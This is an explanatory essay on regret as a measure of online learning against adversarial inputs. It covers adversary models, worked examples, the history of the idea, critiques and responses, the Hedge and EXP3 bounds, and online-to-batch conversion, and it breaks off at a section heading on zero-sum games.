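# Regret as a measure of learning under adversarial inputs: the case for it, the objections and the alternatives

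## What is an online learner, and what is its regret?

Online learning is the part of machine learning that deals with algorithms which make a long run of decisions and find out after each one how it turned out. Most machine learning works in batches instead: an engineer collects training data, fits a model to it and sends the model out into the world, where it stays as it is. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, notes that the batch approach relies on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data. An online learner keeps updating as it goes, so it can also work where that assumption fails. Spam filtering is a good example, since spammers rewrite their messages precisely in order to get past the filter. (The word "online" has nothing to do with the internet. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*,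 traces it to the study of algorithms that must decide before they have all of their input.)

When nobody knows where the data come from, and the source may even be hostile, a learner is usually measured by its regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice it could have stuck with, judged after the fact. Total loss alone would not be a useful measure, because a hostile source can make any learner's losses large. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, finds the idea in a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word "regret" as too emotional. Orabona also credits James Hannan with extending the idea to repeated games in 1957. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe regret as the accepted formal measure of whether an online algorithm can learn, but argue that it stops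 making sense once the source of the losses can react to the learner.

### One round of the game

The learner has a finite list of $K$ actions and plays for $T$ rounds. Each round runs like this:

1. The learner gives every action a probability and draws one action at random. (It may put all of the probability on one action, in which case chance plays no part.)
2. The adversary gives every action a loss between 0 and 1, without seeing which action the learner drew.
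3. The learner pays the loss of the action it drew.
4. The learner gets feedback, and the next round starts.

The loss in each round ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. This scale is a convention, and some authors, including Hartline, count payoffs instead of losses, which flips the signs.

Textbooks disagree about who moves first. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* (Blum and Mansour) has the learner fix its probabilities before the adversary chooses, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) has the adversary go first, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) has both move at once. The order hardly matters, because an adversary that knows the algorithm can compute the probabilities anyway. But the learner's random draw must stay secret until the adversary has committed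 to its choice. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) lets the adversary know the learner's method and all the random bits from earlier rounds, but not those of the current round. An adversary that could see the current bits would assign a loss of 1 to the learner's pick in every round.

An action can be something concrete, like a route to work or a stock to buy, or it can be a rule. Suppose the learner has to predict each day whether it will rain tomorrow, and has ten forecasters to consult. Then action 4 can be "repeat whatever forecaster 4 says", with a loss of 1 when that forecast is wrong and 0 when it is right. The learner can play action 4 every day and still give different answers from day to day. Researchers call such forecasters experts, and they often use the word for any action on the list.

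Feedback comes in two main kinds. With *full information*, the learner sees the losses of all $K$ actions at the end of the round. For example, someone who buys one stock each morning can see from the evening prices how every other stock did. With *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Seldin gives the example of a doctor, who observes what the chosen treatment did for a patient but never finds out what another one would have done. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler choosing among several machines learns only about the one they play, so they have to spend some coins on unpromising machines to find out about them.

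Some problems fall between full information and bandit feedback. A shopkeeper who names a price learns whether the customer accepts it, but not how much more the customer would have paid. The type of feedback can also depend on the tools the learner has. Blum and Mansour describe a driver who picks a route to work each day and learns only how long that route took, which is bandit feedback. If the driver had an app that reported the traffic on every route, the feedback would be full information.

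### What the adversary can react to

An adversary is anything that produces the losses, hostile or not. Theorists use the word because they want guarantees that hold even if the adversary is trying to hurt the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets what each slot machine pays in each round. The theory depends on whether the owner sets all the payouts before opening or adjusts them after watching how a particular gambler plays.

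*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) models the adversary as choosing a list of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ before the game begins. The function $f_t$ takes all the learner's actions up to and including round $t$ and returns the loss for that round. Choosing the functions in advance doesn't limit the adversary, because they already specify a response to every possible history. Adversaries differ in how much of the history $f_t$ depends on.

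An *oblivious adversary* ignores the history. The loss in round $t$ depends only on the action in round $t$, so the losses form a table, fixed before the game begins, with a row for each round and a column for each action. Weather is an everyday example, since carrying an umbrella on Monday has no effect on whether it rains on Tuesday. If the adversary may fill in the table at random, then losses drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the standard assumption in statistics, are a special case.

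A *memory-bounded adversary* reacts to the current action and the last $m$ actions before it, and to nothing earlier. Switching costs are the simplest example, with $m = 1$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe an investor who holds one stock at a time and pays a fixed commission to change to another. If $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss from holding stock $a$ on day $t$, and $c$ is the commission, the investor's loss is

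$$f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) = \ell_t(a_t) + c \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_t \neq a_{t-1}],$$

where the last term equals $c$ if the stock has changed since yesterday and 0 otherwise. (To keep the total between 0 and 1 one has to rescale.) Anything the investor did before yesterday is irrelevant to today's bill.

An *adaptive adversary* without such a limit may react to everything the learner has done since the first round. For example, a supplier who remembers that a buyer gave way in January may hold out for a higher price in December, and the buyer may never fully undo that impression by bargaining harder later. Slivkins lists milder cases: visitors get used to a website's new layout and come to dislike the old one, or a discount brings in customers who grow fond of a product and later pay full price for it.

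The kind of adversary a learner faces depends partly on the learner. For an investor with a small account, the stock market is approximately oblivious. If the investor pays commissions, the market has a memory of one day. For a fund so large that its purchases move prices, the market is adaptive, and it may be hard to say how far back its memory goes.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi add that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only when the learner randomises. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary that knows the algorithm can simulate the whole game beforehand and write its reactions into the table.

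### The formula

Write $a_t$ for the action the learner takes in round $t$, and $\ell_t(a)$ for the loss of action $a$ in that round. Over the whole game the learner pays

$$L_{\text{learner}} = \ell_1(a_1) + \ell_2(a_2) + \dots + \ell_T(a_T),$$

and playing one action $a$ in every single round would have cost

$$L(a) = \ell_1(a) + \ell_2(a) + \dots + \ell_T(a).$$

The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

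$$R_T = L_{\text{learner}} - \min_{a} L(a).$$

The term on the right is the smallest total loss $L(a)$ of any single action $a$. The action with this total is called the *best fixed action in hindsight*. It is fixed because it may not change from round to round, and it is best in hindsight because an observer picks it after round $T$, using the complete table of losses. Under bandit feedback, the learner may not know which action this is even at the end, since it never saw most of the table. For this reason, theorists usually prove bounds on regret, and the learner could only sometimes compute it.

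Blum and Mansour call this quantity *external regret* to distinguish it from kinds of regret that use other comparisons. The benchmark class is the set of strategies the learner is compared with. Here it contains $K$ strategies, one for each action, and each strategy always plays its action.

With an adaptive adversary the formula needs one more convention, because a different action in round 3 might have led to different losses in round 4. External regret takes the losses as they actually came out. In the notation of the previous section it is

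$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \; - \; \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a),$$

so the adversary's behaviour stays the same while the comparison swaps in $a$ for the current round only; *policy regret*, which Arora and colleagues propose instead, uses the losses that would have followed from playing $a$ all along.

### Eight mornings on the road

Suppose a driver can take a bridge or a tunnel to work, and the loss is the delay as a fraction of an hour. An app reports both delays every evening. The driver starts with the bridge, then each day takes the route with the lower total delay so far, keeping the same route if the totals tie. The driver's choice doesn't affect the delays, so the adversary is oblivious.

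| Morning | Bridge | Tunnel | Driver takes | Driver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | bridge | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | bridge | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | tunnel | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | tunnel | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | bridge | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | tunnel | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | tunnel | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | tunnel | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **3.6** | **3.4** | | **4.2** |

Taking the bridge every morning would have given a total loss of 3.6, and taking the tunnel every morning would have given 3.4. The tunnel is therefore the best fixed action in hindsight, and the driver's regret is $4.2 - 3.4 = 0.8$, or 0.1 per morning.

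Regret can also be negative. A driver who took the bridge for the first four mornings and the tunnel for the last four would have lost $1.6 + 1.3 = 2.9$, for a regret of $-0.5$. There is nothing paradoxical about this. The benchmark has the advantage of hindsight but has to stick to one route, while the driver may switch, and a well-timed switch can be worth more than the hindsight. (Perfect foresight on every morning would have brought the loss down to 1.8.)

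Low regret also doesn't mean low loss. If flooding causes a delay of 0.9 on the bridge and 1.0 in the tunnel on each of eight mornings, a driver who always takes the bridge loses 7.2 but has zero regret, because no fixed route would have done better. The driver in the table lost only 4.2 but has a regret of 0.8. Regret measures the gap between the driver's loss and that of the best fixed route, so it can be low even when both losses are high.

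### Regret when chance is involved

When a learner randomises, its loss depends on chance, so theorists average over its random choices. Suppose a driver ignores the app and tosses a fair coin every morning to choose a route. On the losses in the table, this driver's expected total is 3.5, halfway between the totals for the two routes, so the expected regret is 0.1. That is less than the regret of the driver who studied the figures, at least on these eight mornings.

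If the losses are random as well, regret can be averaged in two ways, which can give different answers. *Expected regret* compares the learner with the best action in each run of the game, then averages the difference over runs. *Pseudo-regret* compares the learner's average loss with that of the single action that has the lowest loss on average. Consider one round with two actions, where a separate fair coin decides whether each action loses 0 or 1. The learner loses 1/2 on average whatever it does, and so does each action, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But the best action in hindsight loses 1 only when both actions do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected regret is $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret. The two are equal when the table of losses is fixed in advance and involves no chance, as with the two routes.

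### What "no-regret" means

A regret of 0.8 after eight rounds is hard to interpret without knowing how regret grows as the game gets longer. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, the learner keeps falling behind the benchmark at the same rate. At 0.1 per round, it is 10 behind after a hundred rounds and 100,000 behind after a million. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, which is called *sublinear* growth, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret equals $\sqrt{T}$, it is 10 after a hundred rounds, 100 after ten thousand and 1,000 after a million, so the regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001.

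An algorithm with sublinear regret is called a *no-regret* algorithm. The name is slightly misleading, since the total regret may still grow without bound. The ratio $R_T/T$, which is the difference between the learner's average loss and that of the best fixed action, goes to zero. Orabona's definition requires only that the limit of this ratio be at most zero, which allows for learners that do better than the best fixed action.

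No-regret is also a property of an algorithm, not of a single run. Hartline's version requires the average regret to vanish on every possible sequence of inputs, including those an adversary would choose. The rule in the table, which takes whichever action has done best so far, fails this test, although it did tolerably for eight mornings. Hartline shows that if the two actions alternate as the bad one, the rule can choose the bad one in essentially every round. Either fixed action would have been bad only about half the time, so the average regret stays near 1/2 however long the game lasts.

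## Why compare a learner with a benchmark instead of counting its losses?

Total loss is a poor measure of a learner once an adversary may choose the inputs, and the standard argument for regret starts from there. It has four steps:

1. Without assumptions about the inputs, every learner has a bad worst case, so worst-case total loss can't separate good learners from bad ones.
2. Comparing the learner with a clairvoyant who may change action every round doesn't help, because no learner can keep up with such a clairvoyant either.
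3. The benchmark therefore has to be weaker, such as the best fixed action or the best predictor on a fixed list.
4. Even against a weaker benchmark, the learner has to randomise, and the adversary has to commit to the losses before seeing the result of the draw.

Guessing bits is the simplest game for testing these steps. In each round the learner guesses 0 or 1, the adversary supplies the true bit, and a wrong guess adds 1 to the learner's loss.

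### What goes wrong with total loss

If the learner is deterministic, an adversary that knows its algorithm can work out each guess and supply the opposite bit, so the learner makes 100 mistakes in 100 rounds. The most sophisticated pattern-finder therefore has the same worst-case number of mistakes as the rule "always guess 0".

Randomised learners do better, but none can guarantee an expected error rate below one half. If the bits are fair coin tosses, past bits carry no information about future ones, so every learner is wrong half the time on average. Every learner therefore has some sequence on which its expected error rate is at least one half. A learner that ignores the data and tosses a coin achieves the best possible worst case, because its expected error rate is one half on every sequence, but it would also make 50 mistakes on average on a run of 100 ones. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and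 colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, conclude that "a naive worst-case analysis is fruitless".

One could keep counting losses but assume more about the inputs. Classical statistics assumes that the data come from a stable random process, so that a prediction rule has an expected loss. In the standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) drop that assumption. They observe that this leaves no obvious baseline, so they introduce a class of reference forecasters for comparison.

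Shalev-Shwartz describes a different assumption, called *realizability*: one of the $K$ experts is never wrong, though the learner doesn't know which. The learner can then follow the majority of the experts with a clean record. Whenever it errs, at least half of those experts were wrong too and drop out, so it makes at most $\log_2 K$ mistakes, or 10 with 1,024 experts. Total loss is a perfectly good measure here. The assumption is fragile, though. If every expert slips at least once, the list eventually runs empty and, as Roth, in *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, points out of a close variant, the algorithm no longer has anything to play. Regret keeps the experts and gives up the promise that one of them is perfect. (If one does turn out to be perfect, regret and total loss are the same number.)

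### Which benchmarks can a learner match?

A clairvoyant who sees all the bits in advance and may change its guess every round makes no mistakes, so regret against this clairvoyant equals the learner's total loss. The coin-tosser again ranks first.

Rakhlin (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, proves a result that shows exactly which targets are within reach in this game. Let $\varphi(y)$ be the fraction of mistakes that we are willing to allow on the bit sequence $y$, and suppose that flipping one bit never changes $\varphi$ by more than $1/T$. Then some randomised learner meets the target on every sequence if and only if the target averages at least one half over all $2^T$ sequences:

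$$\frac{1}{2^T}\sum_{y}\varphi(y) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}.$$

One direction is easy. On coin-toss bits every learner is wrong half the time, so no learner can meet a target that averages less than that. For the other direction Rakhlin constructs the learner. Before each guess it works out $\bar\varphi_0$ and $\bar\varphi_1$, the average final allowance if the next bit is 0 and if it is 1, treating all later bits as coin tosses. It then guesses 1 with probability

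$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{T}{2}\left(\bar\varphi_0 - \bar\varphi_1\right),$$

so it leans towards the bit that would leave it with the smaller allowance.

The free clairvoyant corresponds to $\varphi = 0$, which fails the test badly. The best fixed bit nearly passes. It makes a mistake each time the rarer bit occurs, and in 100 coin tosses the rarer side comes up about 46 times on average, 4 short of the required 50. A learner can therefore guarantee at most about 4 more expected mistakes than the best fixed bit, whatever the sequence. In longer games the shortfall is roughly $0.4\sqrt{T}$, which as a fraction of the $T$ rounds shrinks toward zero.

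One can check this by hand with three rounds. The best fixed bit makes no mistakes on 000 and 111 and one mistake on each of the other six sequences, for an average of 0.75. A learner that tosses a fair coin every round makes 1.5 mistakes on average, so the shortfall is 0.75. Rakhlin's construction gives a learner that tosses a fair coin in round 1 and repeats the first bit with probability 3/4 in round 2. In round 3 it repeats the earlier bits if they matched, and tosses a fair coin if they didn't.

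| Bits | Mistakes of best fixed bit | Learner's expected mistakes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 001, 110 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 010, 101 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 011, 100 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75 | 0.75 |

The regret is the same on every sequence, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing carefully.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the intuition for longer lists of experts. Most sequences look random to both the learner and the experts, so no expert gets far ahead of the learner. The hard sequences have structure that one expert exploits, and the learner has to identify that expert quickly. This works only if there are few experts relative to the number of rounds. In the three-round game, eight experts could cover all eight sequences. One of them would always be perfect, so the learner would again be compared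 with the free clairvoyant.

The argument shows that the benchmark must be restricted in some way, but not that it should be restricted to fixed actions. Roth introduces them only as the easiest class to start with, given that an adversary leaves no fixed optimal action to discover.

### What happens without randomness, or without secrecy

An adversary can force a deterministic learner's regret to grow linearly with $T$, even with only two experts. If one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, the adversary can make the learner wrong in all $T$ rounds, while the better expert is wrong in at most $T/2$, so the regret is at least $T/2$. Shalev-Shwartz credits this impossibility result to Thomas Cover.

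Always taking the action with the lowest total loss so far fails even against an adversary who fixes every loss in advance, if the two actions alternate as the worse choice. In Roth's version, the action about to lose 1 always has a total half a point lower than the other's, so the learner picks it and loses 1 in every round after the first.

Roth's remedy is to add random noise to each total before comparing them. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 10, it overturns a half-point lead about 45 per cent of the time, so the learner's loss on this sequence falls from 1 per round to about 0.55. More noise would reduce the loss further on this sequence, but it would make the learner slower to favour an action that really is better.

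A learner that must pick a single action can hedge by choosing at random, but one that can hedge in another way doesn't need to randomize. For example, a forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain might lose 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. These losses equal the chances of error for someone who says "rain" with probability 0.7. In the game that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse, the adversary sees the announced number before it chooses the weather, and the learner can still keep its loss close to that of the best expert.

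If the adversary can predict the learner's random draws, the regret is again at least $T/2$, whatever probabilities the learner chose. This could matter in practice because computers usually produce "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, and an adversary that obtained both could predict every draw.

### Several fields arrive at the same definition

The comparison with a fixed action grew out of a statistical problem about pooling data. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) interview the statistician who published it in 1957. Hannan had been an Army weather forecaster in the Second World War, and sometimes forecast by looking up past days with similar conditions and predicting whatever had followed them. As a doctoral student he worked under Herbert Robbins, who was studying how much one could gain by pooling data from many decision problems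 of the same form. In Robbins's version, all the data arrived before any decision was due. Hannan later worked on repeated games, where decisions come one at a time.

Hannan's strategy responds at each stage to a smoothed record of the opponent's past moves. In a 1957 paper, Hannan measured its performance by the player's average loss minus a benchmark, the lowest average loss available to someone who knew how often the opponent would make each move but not when. A fixed action's total loss depends only on those frequencies, so this difference is the regret per round.

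The smoothing is essential because responding to the plain record fails against some sequences, as Li finds in a thesis on matching pennies (a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ). Hannan responded to a randomly perturbed record instead, which is the idea behind Roth's noise.

David Blackwell reached the same result by another route. In an October 1955 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, later published as *The prediction of sequences* (Blackwell, 2003), he already sought predictions that are reliable against every possible sequence. The task was to watch a string of 0s and 1s for as long as one liked, then pick a moment when the next two digits would not be 1, 0. Blackwell found that one can get arbitrarily close to a reliability of 3/4 but cannot reach it.

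In 1956 Blackwell published a theorem on when a player can force the average payoff towards a chosen set in games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) apply the theorem to regret in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*. The list contains the player's regret for each action, and the chosen set consists of the lists with no positive entries. A player who can force the average towards that set has no regret in the long run.

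Cover took up sequence prediction in the 1960s, and information theorists developed it alongside data compression. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) quotes a 1977 paper by Cover and Shenhar that treats the data as the outcome of a game against a "malevolent intelligent nature". Some benchmarks in this tradition are richer than a fixed action. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) compares the learner with every predictor with finite memory, and its learner matches the best of them in the long run using a method from file compression.

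Computer scientists introduced prediction with expert advice in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in work by Littlestone and Warmuth, by Vovk, and by De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman. Early results concerned the ratio between the learner's loss and the best expert's. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues believed they were the first to give precise bounds on the difference between the two losses, called regret.

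In 1993, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a randomised rule for choosing among forecasters. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi identify this rule as an unrecognised Hannan strategy. *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (Kolata, The New York Times, 2006) reports that Foster and Vohra later learned of at least 16 earlier discoveries of their result since the 1950s. Vohra found that each discoverer had given it a different name. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi also suggest that Hannan's cryptic style and notation helped keep his 1957 paper obscure.

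Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi date the meeting of the fields to the mid-1990s, when it became clear that they had been working in parallel with separate vocabularies. The argument above helps explain why they arrived at the same definition. Anyone who gives up a probability model needs another baseline, and no learner can match full foresight, so a limited set of strategies scored in hindsight is a natural choice. The repetition is some evidence that the definition doesn't just reflect one field's taste. It is weaker evidence that the definition captures what people want from a learner, because all of these researchers also wanted something they could prove.

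### Recht's complaint

Ben Recht, who teaches machine learning and control at Berkeley, writes that students invariably ask why anyone should care about regret. He answers with a guessing game in *Should Have Known Better* (2 April 2026). Player Two writes down a sequence of reds and blues in advance, and Player One guesses one colour per round. Someone who knew the whole sequence would get a perfect score, while Player One can't expect more than about half. But if the person who knew the sequence had to name a single colour for the entire game, and reds and blues were equally common, that person would also get half right. Player One could do as well by guessing at random.

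Recht finds this comparison confusing however often he explains it. The learner, which has a flexible strategy but lacks information, is compared with an imaginary player that has all the information but hardly any options. It isn't clear why the difference between their scores should matter.

Recht makes an exception for slot machines that pay out at random with fixed averages. No policy can beat always playing the machine with the higher average, so the best fixed action is what a player would want to have done. The same is true of a medical trial that has to find the better of two treatments. Recht also doesn't object to worst-case methods as such. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys algorithms designed to score well no matter what outcomes occur.

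The textbook reply is that the list of experts is a modelling choice. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi suggest reading it as a statistical model, with each expert the ideal forecaster for one possible state of the world. Low regret is then a robustness requirement. Even if the model is wrong, the learner must do almost as well as the expert that best fits the observed data. On this reading, the benchmark's odd mixture of hindsight and few options is familiar from ordinary statistics, where one also chooses from a limited family of models after seeing the data.

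Shalev-Shwartz proves that a learner can expect to make at most $\sqrt{(T \ln K)/2}$ more mistakes than the best of $K$ experts over $T$ rounds. In the colour game, with two experts and 100 rounds, that is about 6 more mistakes. If 90 of the colours are red, the expert that always guesses red makes 10 mistakes, so this learner expects at least 84 correct guesses, while a coin-tosser expects 50. Regret distinguishes the two learners, which worst-case total loss could not do.

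But if the colours alternate, each fixed colour is right 50 times, and the coin-tosser has an expected regret of zero despite missing an obvious pattern. Adding a third expert, "the opposite of last round's colour", fixes this. That expert is right at least 99 times, and the allowance grows only to about 7.4, so the learner's expected number of correct guesses is now at least 91. Someone had to think of alternation beforehand, though, and the reply doesn't explain how to do that.

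The reply explains why the benchmark can't have both full knowledge and full freedom, but the fact that a learner can match a benchmark isn't a reason to care whether it does. Recht gives a more indirect justification in two follow-up posts. In *Calibrated Games* (2026), he calls it unfair that a second player can always answer with the opposite bit, and returns to regret as one possible way to judge the first player. In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), he doubts that regret against an adversary is useful on its own, but values regret bounds for what they imply about prediction on new data, optimisation and equilibrium in games.

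## How small can regret be kept, and what follows when it is small?

No learner can keep up with full foresight, so learners have to be judged against a more limited benchmark. Regret uses such a benchmark, but it would be of little use if no learner could keep it low, or if low regret implied nothing else of interest. A short algorithm called Hedge keeps regret close to the lowest level that any learner can guarantee, and learning theorists have derived several more familiar guarantees from low regret.

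### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge also goes by the names exponential weights and multiplicative weights. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, credits it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. The algorithm keeps a positive number, called a weight, for each of the $K$ actions. All the weights start at 1, and each round runs like this:

1. Hedge draws an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
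2. It sees the losses of all $K$ actions.
3. It multiplies the weight of each action $a$ by $e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}$.

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, which someone has to choose beforehand. If $\eta$ is 0.1, an action that loses 1 keeps about 90 per cent of its weight, and an action that loses 0 keeps all of it. After $t$ rounds, an action with total loss $L_t(a)$ has weight $e^{-\eta L_t(a)}$.

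With a very large $\eta$, Hedge nearly always takes the action with the lowest total loss so far, as the driver did when choosing between the bridge and the tunnel. With a very small $\eta$, it gives every action nearly the same probability. On the driver's eight mornings, Hedge with $\eta = 0.83$ has an expected loss of about 3.68 and a regret of 0.28, compared with 0.8 for the driver.

The difference is larger on the alternating sequence, where choosing the action with the lowest total so far picks the bad one in almost every round. In a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions, Hedge would use a learning rate of about 0.024. At that rate, a lead of half a point shifts its probabilities only slightly, so it picks the bad action about 50.3 per cent of the time.

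### Why the bound holds

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. When Hedge loses a lot, this sum shrinks quickly, but it can never fall below the weight of the best action, so Hedge can't lose much more than the best action does.

Let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights after round $t$, so $W_0 = K$. Let $m_t$ be Hedge's expected loss in round $t$, $M$ its total expected loss over all $T$ rounds, and $L^*$ the total loss of the best fixed action.

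1. The probability $p_t(a)$ is the share of action $a$ in the sum $W_{t-1}$, so
$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_a p_t(a)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}.$$
The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of the action that Hedge draws.
2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits this average for any random $X$ between 0 and 1. It is at most $e^{-\eta m_t + \eta^2/8}$. (The 8 appears because such an $X$ has a variance of at most 1/4, and the lemma uses half of that.)
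3. Multiplying these limits over all $T$ rounds gives
$$W_T \le K e^{-\eta M + \eta^2 T/8}.$$
4. The sum includes the weight of the best action, and no weight is negative, so $W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$.
5. Putting the two inequalities together and taking logarithms gives $-\eta L^* \le \ln K - \eta M + \eta^2 T/8$, which rearranges to
$$M - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left-hand side is Hedge's expected regret. On the right, $(\ln K)/\eta$ is the cost of starting without knowing which action is best, and a faster learning rate reduces it. The other term, $\eta T/8$, is the cost of reacting to losses that turn out to mean nothing, and a faster learning rate increases it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8 (\ln K)/T}$, which gives the bound already used in the colour game:

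$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}}.$$

Seldin first proves a bound twice this size with a cruder inequality in step 2, and leaves the sharper version as an exercise.

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.043. Each term of the bound is then about 54, so the regret is at most 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. The number of experts matters little because it enters the bound only through its logarithm, and a million experts would raise the bound to 263. Halving the bound per round takes four times as many rounds.

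This learning rate can be set only if $T$ is known in advance. If $T$ is unknown, Hedge can use a rate that shrinks over time, $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{(\ln K)/t}$, and the guarantee becomes $\sqrt{T \ln K}$, or about 152 in the example.

The proof makes no assumption about how the adversary chooses the losses, so the bound also covers external regret against an adaptive adversary. However, the bound averages over Hedge's random draws. In a single run of 10,000 rounds, the variation in total loss due to these draws has a standard deviation of at most 50.

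### No learner can do much better

Suppose the adversary sets each entry in the table of losses to 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. As in the bit-guessing game, every learner then has an expected loss of $T/2$. Each fixed action also loses $T/2$ on average, but the benchmark is whichever action loses least on the table drawn. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that action loses about 4,923 on average. Every learner therefore has an average regret of about 77 over these tables, and at least that much on some table.

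The best possible guarantee for this game thus lies between 77 and 107. With 1,000 actions, the figures are about 162 and 186, and their ratio approaches 1 in long games with many actions. Seldin calls such a close match between what an algorithm achieves and what is possible extremely rare. Even an adversary that ignores the learner completely is enough to establish the lower figure.

Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona, in *Online Learning Algorithms*, give a similar argument for learners that choose a point in a continuous region, such as the settings of a model. If the region has diameter $D$ and the losses have slopes up to $L$, random signs force regret of at least $(LD/4)\sqrt{2T}$.

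Regret can be kept smaller in some games. Orabona describes one in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round, and its loss is the squared difference between the guess and the adversary's number. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps the regret below $4 + 4\ln T$, which is about 41 after 10,000 rounds, even if the adversary picks its number after seeing the guess. Squared error is curved, so near misses add very little loss, and the average moves less and less as the numbers accumulate. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is therefore due to losses without such curvature, including the table of losses that Hedge faces.

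### The price of bandit feedback

Hedge needs the loss of every action, but a learner with bandit feedback sees only the loss of the action it took. The EXP3 algorithm therefore estimates every action's loss and runs Hedge on the estimates. It divides the observed loss by the probability of the action it took, and uses 0 as the estimate for every other action. If an action has probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.5, its estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.5.

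These estimates are right on average but very noisy, and the noise increases the regret bound to $\sqrt{2KT \ln K}$. With $K = 10$ actions and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round.

No bandit learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{KT}$. The adversary can make one action better than the rest by about $\sqrt{K/T}$, which is 3 percentage points in this example. A learner that divides its 10,000 rounds evenly tries each action 1,000 times, and chance differences between the observed averages are about as large as the real difference. According to Seldin, a more recent algorithm called Tsallis-INF reaches the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, so the remaining factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$ came from EXP3 rather than from the problem.

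### Prediction on new data

Now suppose each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution rather than chosen by an adversary. An engineer has $T$ examples and wants a rule with low *risk*, which is the rule's expected loss on a new example.

The engineer can run an online learner through the examples once and write down the rule it holds before each of them, $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_T$. The learner settled on $f_t$ before it saw example $t$, so that example is a fair test of $f_t$. On average, the loss in round $t$ equals the risk of $f_t$. The average loss of any fixed rule $f$ over the examples likewise equals the risk of $f$ on average. Dividing the regret by $T$ therefore gives

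$$\text{average risk of } f_1,\dots,f_T \;\le\; \text{risk of the best fixed rule} + \frac{R_T}{T},$$

where both sides are averages over the random examples. The engineer can draw one of the $T$ rules at random and use it from then on. If the loss is convex, which means that averaging two rules never gives a loss above the average of their losses, the engineer can use the average of all the rules instead. This is *online-to-batch conversion*, and any learner with sublinear regret will do.

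With 10 experts and 10,000 examples, Hedge's average risk comes within 1.1 percentage points of the best expert's. That figure is an average, and the engineer might draw an unlucky set of examples. Orabona also proves a bound that holds with any desired probability, and at 95 per cent the gap is at most 6.5 points. The ordinary method is to pick the expert with the lowest loss on the 10,000 examples, and the theorem Orabona gives for it allows a gap of 6.9 points. So when the data are random, the guarantee for a learner designed to withstand an adversary is about as good as the guarantee for the ordinary method.

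The same argument applies to optimisation. Engineers fit many models by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a random example and adjusts the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example. One can treat each example as an adversary's move and bound the regret $R_T$ over $T$ steps. If the losses are convex, the average of the models produced over those steps has an expected loss within $R_T/T$ of the best possible model's.

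### Equilibrium in zero-sum games

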